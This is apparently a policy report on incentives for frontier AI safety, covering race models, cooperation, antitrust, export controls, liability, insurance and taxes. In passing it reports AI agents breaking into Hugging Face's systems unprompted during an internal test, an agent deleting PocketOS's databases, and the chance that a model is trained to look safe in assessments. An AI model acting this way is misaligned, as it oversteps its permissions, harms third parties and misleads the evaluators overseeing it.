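Detailed reports on internal models could help rivals copy a research method or help thieves choose what to steal, so the FRONTIER Act allows companies to redact what they publish. But the redacted parts may be the ones the public most needs, as with METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Giving unredacted reports to a regulator or a licensed assessor is a reasonable compromise, if they can keep the reports secure.

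If release rules don't cover internal use, a developer that expects a refusal can keep its best model inside the company and say little about it. A strict rule could therefore leave the public knowing less about the most capable systems. Those models could also still leak. The Centre for Future Generations cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA as a case of a model spreading without its developer's permission.

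Early restrictions could also prevent useful research. The centre notes that developers may deliberately build dangerous versions of a model to improve their safety methods, and a complete ban on such models would stop this work. Exempting safety research avoids part of the problem but makes the rule harder to enforce. A regulator could instead approve particular experiments in advance, with tight limits on who can use the model, although researchers would lose time waiting for permission.

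## Do deployment rules survive competition between companies and countries?

The developer in the running example has had no rivals so far. Suppose instead that two developers have equally good models, and each expects to earn $5 billion over the next 20 months, or $250 million a month. If a rule delays only one of them by three months, that company loses $750 million in sales. If a fifth of its customers also move to the rival for good, it loses another $850 million over the remaining 17 months. The rival could gain the whole $1.6 billion.

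If the rule delays both companies by three months, and their next models are also delayed by three months, neither takes customers from the other. Each still earns about $5 billion, but three months later. A developer that would oppose a limit on itself alone might therefore accept the same limit on everyone.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

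A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

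*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, so capability matters more than in the previous example.

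| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but lowers it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

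A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, models the possibility that a team gives up when it learns it is far behind, which lowers the risk. Publishing measurements of progress could therefore ease competition when one team is clearly ahead and intensify it when the race is close.

The 2013 model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The more capable team wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If a rule makes both teams raise safety to 0.9, their scores fall equally, so the same team wins and the chance of disaster drops to 10%. If the rule binds only the more capable team, the other team wins and the chance of disaster is still 50%.

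The model has a single finish line, while real developers release one AI system after another. Its teams also bear the full harm of any disaster they cause, so competition is the only source of danger. Real developers would bear only part of the harm, which gives them less reason to be careful even without rivals.

### When companies can trust each other

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask when companies can avoid such a race. The table illustrates their answer with invented profits for one company, in billions of dollars.

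| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 2 |
| Careless | 6 | 3 |

The company earns an extra $1 billion by being careless, whatever its rival does. If the rival has the same choices, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up careless and earn $3 billion each, although they would earn $5 billion each if both were careful.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Companies cooperate more readily when they gain a lot from being careful together (the 5), lose little if they are careful and a rival is not (the 2), gain little by exploiting a careful rival (the 6), and suffer badly if everyone is careless (the 3). The fifth factor is trust, which is how likely each company thinks it is that the other will be careful.

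Trust cannot solve the problem in the table, because a company earns more by being careless even when its rival is certain to be careful. But if exploiting a careful rival earned only $4 billion, the company would do better by being careful whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. A release rule can solve the original problem without trust if it costs a careless company more than $1 billion on average.

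Askell and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain from being early. Regulation, liability and customers' demands have raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. The companies still compete hard on research. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may matter less than people assume, since a later company can learn from the leader's work and mistakes.

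### What the companies have done

Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022. The company says it held the model back to test its safety and to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The race began anyway, much as it would in the two-team example if only one side held back.

The delay did not ruin Anthropic, however. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay by Karpf (2026), describes the company as currently winning the race. This supports the view that being first is not decisive, although a few months may matter more now that developers have much larger bills.

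Anthropic's founding also added a competitor to the race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they did not feel its leaders were taking their concerns seriously. In the 2013 model, an extra team usually increases the danger, but all teams in that model have the same motives. A more careful company near the front could reduce the danger if it does not have to copy its rivals to stay there.

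In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles what the 2013 model predicts for a race in which everyone's capability is public. In such a race, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a company with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's policy is much less extreme, and its six-week delay in November did not depend on what rivals did.

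Laboratory evidence also suggests that people take risks because they fear losing ground. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a player's own risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe play, along with a taste for risk. A company's board has more time and advice than these players had, but also far more to lose by coming second.

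In 2026, an open letter and several essays called for a joint slowdown. The most prominent was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

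Anthropic immediately committed, on its own, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Under Amodei's proposal, however, limits on the pace of progress would have to apply to frontier developers throughout the democratic world, and later to other countries. In the profit table, this is an offer to be careful if the rival will be too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, backed the proposal the same day.

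The agreement that companies actually signed on 29 September was much weaker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence between President Trump and six companies. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check those controls, hires an outside evaluator, and gives a board committee responsibility for fixing problems. But the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method.

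The accord covers training as well as release, so it reaches further into development than many laws do. It could also build some trust, because outside evaluators may notice if a company neglects its controls. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks its commitments faces no legal penalty, and none of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops new models.

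### Would a private agreement be legal?

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors simply to produce less. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court treated a joint slowdown as automatically illegal, even a very good safety argument would probably not save it.

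Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down together with an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is much safer legally, but it does not remove a company's fear that a rival will release first.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Officials are sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former division head, said the law already allows genuine work on safety.

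Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar policy would help AI developers warn each other about new ways to get around safeguards. But as the Mondaq article notes, the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a joint slowdown needs.

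A law that sets the same limit for every company avoids this problem because companies can comply without having to agree on anything with their competitors. It also binds companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, which is why Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow the pace.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Companies could have an innocent reason to want regulation. In the profit table, each company would earn $5 billion if both were careful, but neither can trust the other's promise to be careful, so both want the government to enforce those promises. The earlier example of a developer and a downstream company had the same structure.

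Critics see an attempt to keep out smaller rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats Le Pogam's objection that heavy rules favour established companies. It adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A start-up could not pay that, and an evaluator paid that much has a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

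Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should exempt smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. But such an exemption, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, ends once a challenger is big enough to threaten the leaders.

A company that asks for a rule may have mixed motives, but legislators can look at how much the rule would hurt that company instead of trying to settle what its motives are. If everyone has to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the leading company loses more than a start-up that has no such model. A rule that requires $50 million of paperwork from every developer would barely affect the leader, while its challengers would struggle. The leader's sincerity is therefore much better supported by a request for the 90-day wait than by a request for the paperwork.

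Technology companies have also lobbied against regulation, often by arguing that it would let China get ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting fields such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Companies can profit from this argument whether or not it is true, so it should be checked against what foreign developers can do.

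### Can a rule reach developers abroad?

A government can influence a foreign developer by controlling access to customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever it is based. In the running example, the $1 billion of safety work pays for itself only if at least a third of the $10 billion in sales depends on approval. One market with 20% of sales is too small to make the developer do the work, but two such markets are enough if they require the same work, so governments gain influence by agreeing on a standard.

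Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules could lead countries to compete for them by offering looser ones. Release rules have an advantage over training rules here because they are harder to escape by moving. A developer that moves from California to Singapore no longer has to obey a Californian limit on training, but it still has to pass a European test to sell in Europe.

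A developer's home government can cut off a model's customers abroad as well as at home. When the US restricted Fable 5 in June, customers all over the world lost the model, and no other government could have caused that so quickly.

Neither kind of power works well on a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can use the model, and can often remove its safeguards with further training. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little from release, and so lose little if a foreign regulator refuses approval. The regulator can still bind local companies that sell access to the model or build products on it, but criminals who download it will ignore the rules.

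Foreign and published models therefore limit how long a refusal protects people. If an American regulator blocks a model that is good at hacking, and a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable one nine months later, the refusal has delayed the threat by nine months. That delay is valuable mainly if software companies use it to repair their systems.

Chinese developers face rules too. Wang and Gewirtz point out in *State control* that the Chinese government requires security assessments, tests how models handle politically sensitive subjects, and has restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers. A developer may spend heavily to satisfy the government without making its model less useful to hackers, because the tests largely concern other things.

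### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind, but he has an interest in the answer because he wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto cites revenue, benchmark scores and a recent mathematical result, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead that China's developers will struggle to catch up. These measures may not agree, since a developer can be closer on tests than in sales.

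If the leading developers slow down, they use up this lead. By the time their followers catch up, the time society has gained to prepare always equals the original lead. For example, suppose developers with a nine-month lead halve their pace while their followers carry on as before. The lead would disappear after 18 months. In that time the leaders would make nine months' worth of progress at their old pace, so society would gain nine months to prepare.

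Restricting chip exports could extend it. Having fewer advanced chips limits how many experiments a developer can run and how large its training runs can be. In the table, export controls cut the followers' pace by a quarter, which is an assumption made for illustration.

| Lead at the start | Time gained if followers keep their pace | Time gained if controls slow followers by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
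| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. With chip controls of this strength, every estimate in his range for the lead allows at least one year, while without them only the top of the range does. This explains why he calls for both slower progress and strict export limits.

The effect of American export controls is uncertain. Wang and Gewirtz write that the controls have dealt "crippling blows" to leading Chinese technology companies. But they also report that the Chinese government has stopped companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, to help the domestic chip industry. Some of the chip shortage is therefore the result of China's own policy, and if its chip industry succeeds, American controls will slow Chinese developers less. But even without controls, companies that learn by copying the leaders' models would slow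 down somewhat whenever the leaders did.

### Would other countries agree to the same limits?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed a joint slowdown. According to Alberto, Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to exclude China from the global governance of AI. Under the plan, China would accept limits on chips as well as on development, so it has some reason to see it that way. The two governments still agreed in September to talks on AI.

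Some people favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They tend to see the countries as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by speeding up whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that supporters of a race overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger of an accident, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

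If that is right, the countries are closer to the version of the profit table in which exploiting a careful rival earns only $4 billion. Each would then prefer to be careful if it thought the other probably would be, and the main obstacle would be mistrust. Transformer's article suggests that American companies have misrepresented China's aims in AI, which could make trust lower than it should be.

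Countries can check a release rule more easily than a limit on training. An American agency can buy access to a Chinese product, or download a published model, and test it without China's help. The agency would need inspectors inside a Chinese company, or reliable information about the company's computers, to learn whether it has slowed down its research. Governments could therefore start with a shared standard for products, although that would do little about models a company builds and keeps for its own use.

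## Would liability, insurance or taxes change what developers build?

A developer can ignore a product standard when it uses a model only inside the company. It has more reason to care about a charge for harm, such as damages after an accident, an insurance premium or a tax, because it would have to pay whether or not the model was on sale.

Tort law lets people who suffer harm seek damages from whoever caused it. Hugging Face, for example, could in principle have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, even though it happened during an internal test.

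### Fault and strict liability

In the running example, a developer can spend $1 billion on safety work. Suppose the work cuts the chance that the model causes $100 billion of external harm from 3% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $3 billion to $1 billion, so society gains from the work. If nobody can make the developer pay for the harm, and no release rule applies, the developer gains nothing.

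Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law applies this rule to activities that are uncommon and very dangerous even when done carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the developer in the example is strictly liable and can pay in full, the safety work saves it $2 billion in expected damages, so it does the work.

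People harmed by AI would usually have to prove fault, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law review article, that they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, deciding not to build the system doesn't count as such a precaution.

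If courts always recognised the $1 billion of work as reasonable care, a fault rule would give the developer a strong incentive to do it. The developer would owe $3 billion on average if it skipped the work and nothing otherwise. But if victims could prove fault only a quarter of the time, skipping the work would cost the developer $750 million on average, less than the work itself.

| Rule | Expected damages without the work | Expected damages with the work | Value of the work to the developer |
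|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Strict liability, developer can pay $20 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Fault, victims can always prove it | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| Fault, victims can prove it a quarter of the time | $0.75 billion | $0 | $0.75 billion |

Strict liability also affects whether a developer builds a model at all. For example, a model might still have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm after the safety work, and its developer might expect a profit of $500 million before any damages. Under a fault rule, a careful developer pays for none of that harm, so it builds the model. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1 billion in damages, so it drops the project.

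Under either rule, victims have to prove which system harmed them. Weil expects this to be easier than for climate change, because many AI harms will be traceable to one system and the company behind it. That seems right for an agent that breaks into a computer and leaves records of what it did. Tracing the harm is much harder if a terrorist consulted three companies' models and a textbook. A reader of Weil's summary adds that few people could afford to search a developer's files.

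Delay weakens the incentive further. If the developer would have to pay ten years from now and discounts future money by 10% a year, the $2 billion saving is worth about $700 million today. Courts can reduce this problem by adding interest to the damages.

### When the company cannot pay

A company can't pay out more than it has, and limited liability means its shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the developer in the example could pay only $20 billion of the $100 billion, the safety work would save it an expected $400 million (2% of $20 billion). That is less than the $1 billion the work costs, so the developer would not do it. It would need to be able to pay at least $50 billion for the work to be worthwhile.

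The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that limited liability makes sense only if a company's harms are insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. It concludes that regulators have to act before a catastrophe because nobody can pay for one afterwards.

Liability puts the least pressure on the developers that are worth the least. Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments in September 2026 to cover the whole $100 billion, and it could raise more by selling shares, although their price would probably collapse after a disaster. A start-up worth $1 billion could cover only a small part of the $100 billion, so it would value the same safety work at only $20 million.

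Liability can also fail to deter a rich company if the harm is large enough. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to a company that could pay at most $1 trillion. And if the disaster killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

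Weil wants to make developers pay for these uncompensable risks before a disaster happens. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, partly to deter conduct that compensation alone would not. He would have courts award them when an AI system causes a smaller accident related to a risk of catastrophe.

For example, if the $20 billion developer caused the $100 billion harm, $80 billion of it would go unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is $2.4 billion without the safety work and $800 million with it. Suppose the same weakness also causes minor accidents ten times as often, so the chance of one is 30% without the work and 10% with it. A court could then award $8 billion in punitive damages for each minor accident.

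The developer would expect to pay $2.4 billion in punitive damages without the work (30% of $8 billion) and $800 million with it, a saving of $1.6 billion. The work also saves $400 million in ordinary damages, so it is worth $2 billion in total, the same as if the developer could pay for the whole disaster.

Weil's proposal depends on minor accidents happening first. He accepts that it would work poorly for dangers that give little warning, or that developers expect to give little warning. A developer could also prevent the minor accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. In the example, a $100 million filter that stopped two-thirds of these accidents would save the developer $1.6 billion in punitive damages, even if the $100 billion harm remained just as likely. To address this, Weil would make the award depend heavily on whether the best ways of preventing the minor accident would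 also have reduced the risk of disaster.

Courts would then have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. They would also need new law, because American courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his version. Legislatures can also announce the rule in advance, while courts have to wait for a case. If AI advanced very quickly, the first cases might end too late to influence anyone.

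### What Congress and the courts are considering

Several American proposals would make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), individuals, groups and government lawyers could sue in federal court. Companies that deploy AI could also be liable if they misuse it.

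Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would allow both fault-based and strict liability claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that victims of a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. This would remove much of the difficulty of proof that Weil describes. When a developer and a downstream company both contributed to a harm, victims could seek full damages from either, which helps if one is a start-up with no money.

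Interest in liability grew after the summer's incidents. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the end of the month, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

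A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This is the most relevant change for external harm, because third parties have no contract with the developer and can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

Courts are already hearing claims under existing law. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her to produce sexually explicit images. She is suing only the company that made the chatbot, not the users who asked for the images. Her claims include negligence and strict liability for defective design. If she wins on the design claim, developers of image models will have a financial reason to prevent such images even where no law bans them.

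The solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the company alleges that Google's AI search summaries invented a government lawsuit against it, and that customers cancelled their contracts after reading about it. In an earlier case, Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. The airline paid as the company using the chatbot, so the case gave model developers little direct reason to change anything.

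### The case against wide liability

The blog Hyperdimensional opposes making developers pay for whatever other people do with their models. Its *Where We Are Headed Part II* compares AI to railroads and other technologies that much of the economy depends on. In the United States, providers of those technologies have little or no tort liability for downstream misuse, though they can still be liable for their own misconduct and for breaking other laws.

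The comparison between AI developers and electricity companies is stronger for some harms than others. An electricity company can't tell whether a customer is running a hospital or forging banknotes, but an AI developer can often see a dangerous request and refuse it. The comparison also barely applies to an agent that breaks into a computer when nobody asked it to.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues more narrowly that existing law is enough for the next few years. Courts can already apply tort law to AI, whereas Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It proposes new duties to publish safety information and a temporary ban on states passing some kinds of AI law. This approach avoids setting rules before anyone knows which harms will be common, but victims would still have trouble proving their claims and collecting compensation.

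Broad liability can also stop developers from releasing useful models, because they pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion and be worth another $15 billion to its users, but would cause $12 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $13 billion, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 billion and so wouldn't release it. Liability can drive away suppliers too, as it did when chemical companies stopped selling plastics for medical implants.

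### What insurance could do

An insurer agrees to pay damages in return for a premium. To cover the whole $100 billion harm, it would have to charge at least $3 billion for the model without the safety work and $1 billion for the model with it. The developer could save $2 billion by doing the work. The developer would pay the premium in advance, so a long court case would not weaken the incentive. The insurer would also base the price on its own estimate of the danger, which helps when a developer is too optimistic.

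The insurer has to be able to tell the two models apart. If it charged $2 billion for either, the developer would save nothing by doing the safety work and would no longer fear the damages, so insurance would make it less careful. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says insurers often use simulated tests to estimate how likely an AI system is to make errors. These tests make underwriting (deciding whether to insure a risk and at what price) a kind of audit.

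Developers also have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If a company can lose only $20 billion, insuring the other $80 billion of a $100 billion harm would benefit victims but not the company. Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous abilities. Developers would need it before training a model as well as before deploying it, so a developer that could not find an insurer could not train the model.

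That would currently stop a lot of training, because insurers do not sell nearly enough cover. In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims itself. With $300 million of cover, the safety work in the running example would be worth only $6 million to the insurer, which could hardly offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

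A year later, the reinsurer Munich Re was offering up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

Anthropic has also warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic added that it might be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. Insurers' behaviour supports the warning.

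Many insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard American policies published optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file, and AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader, "absolute" exclusion from Berkley, which applies to any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI.

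Insurers worry most about one fault causing many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But if thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one error could produce thousands of claims. Insurers normally pay claims using premiums from customers who don't make any, which doesn't work when everyone claims at the same time.

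In cyber insurance, by contrast, leading insurers now state that they cover AI-related security failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* But a policy with $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The magazine also describes an AI agent that deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company. The agent had valid access, so a policy written for break-ins might not pay.

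These exclusions mostly affect the companies that use AI, but they could influence developers too. A hospital that can't insure itself against an agent's mistakes has more reason to demand a safer agent or to insist that the developer share the losses, though it could also stop using agents.

Insurance can create bad incentives too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could give the September accord some force. An insurer might refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the accord. Executives would then have a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from writing it down. Some industry officials want the government to cover the largest losses. If it did so without charging developers more for riskier models, they would have no more reason to prevent those losses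 than they do now.

### Taxes on computing and on risk

A government could tax the computing power that developers use. This is relatively easy to measure, and the EU already makes developers estimate it before large training runs. But the tax would be the same for safe and dangerous models of the same size, and would hardly affect a small model that was good at designing weapons. It could also make safety work more expensive. If half of the $1 billion of safety work went on computing, a 20% tax would raise the total cost to $1.1 billion.

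A tax on measured risk would reward the work directly. If officials set the tax at the assessed chance of the $100 billion harm multiplied by its size, the developer would owe $3 billion without the work and $1 billion with it. Because the government would collect the tax before any harm occurred, the incentive would not depend on a victim surviving to sue or on the developer being able to pay for a disaster.

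The risk is hard to measure. If the assessment showed the risk falling only from 3% to 2.5%, the work would save the developer $500 million and would not be worth doing. A developer could also train its model to look safe in the assessment. A tax alone can't make developers with different private beliefs choose the right size of trial release.

Dearer computing can still improve safety by making developers build less capable models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's share of total performance determines its chance of winning a race. Its performance and safety are

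*p* = *B* × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>,

*s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × *p*<sup>−θ</sup>,

where *X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub> are the computing power it uses for performance and for safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productively it uses them. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The exponent θ shows how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety, *s*, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 10% chance of one.

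When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a tax leads each developer to halve the computing it uses for safety research and for improving performance. If θ is 2, a developer's chance of causing a disaster falls from 10% to about 7%, because its weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises from 10% to about 12%, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of a weaker system.

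Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues think a significant conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they also cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get larger. They solved their equations numerically for many values, so their results are not proved in general. In their model of the race, every developer keeps competing, but a real tax could make some drop out.

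A government could avoid the problem by taxing only the computing that improves performance. In these equations, if θ is above zero, a developer that cuts its performance computing and keeps its safety computing the same always becomes safer. But such a tax would give developers a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work, and tax inspectors would struggle to tell the difference.

### Combining liability with regulation

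Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and he opposes weakening existing liability. In his November essay, which Zvi quotes, he says developers should pay for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. His position is less strict than Weil's, since a developer that took reasonable care would not have to pay.

Weil thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI policy. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue in Lawfare that it is useful but secondary, and that regulation is probably the better choice if a country can have only one. LawAI sets out an argument on Weil's side, that regulators have to decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree about them. Ordinary liability needs less agreement in advance, because a court can wait to see what harm occurs. The punitive damages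 he proposes would lose part of this advantage, since courts would have to quantify the disputed risk.

The running example supports using both a release test and strict liability. When $7 billion of the model's $10 billion comes from internal use, a release test makes the safety work worth only $900 million to the developer. Strict liability for a company that can pay $20 billion makes it worth $400 million. Neither alone covers the $1 billion cost, but together they make the work worth $1.3 billion, assuming the model is equally dangerous inside the company and after release.

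Some companies would prefer a law that protected them from lawsuits if they followed the rules. Amodei rejects this idea, and uninformative tests are a good reason to agree with him. If passing the government's test ended a developer's liability, the developer would have no financial reason to fix a danger it knew about but the testers had missed.

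## Can subsidies, public purchasing and spending requirements direct money to safety?

A government can pay for part of developers' safety work or require them to spend more on it, instead of charging them for harm. In the running example, a developer earns $7 billion of its $10 billion internally, and a release test makes the $1 billion of safety work worth $900 million to it. The work costs $100 million more than it is worth to the developer, so a fairly small subsidy could change its decision.

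### Tax credits

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends on something from its tax bill. With a 20% credit for safety spending, the work costs the developer $800 million, which is less than the $900 million it gains. The developer therefore does the work, which raises its expected profit from $8.5 billion to $8.6 billion. The government gives up $200 million in tax.

The release test provides most of the incentive here. The table shows the credit the developer would need to break even on the work under the rules from earlier sections.

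| Rule | Value of the work to the developer | Credit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | 100% |
| Strict liability, developer can pay $20 billion | $0.4 billion | 60% |
| Release test | $0.9 billion | 10% |
| Release test and strict liability | $1.3 billion | None |

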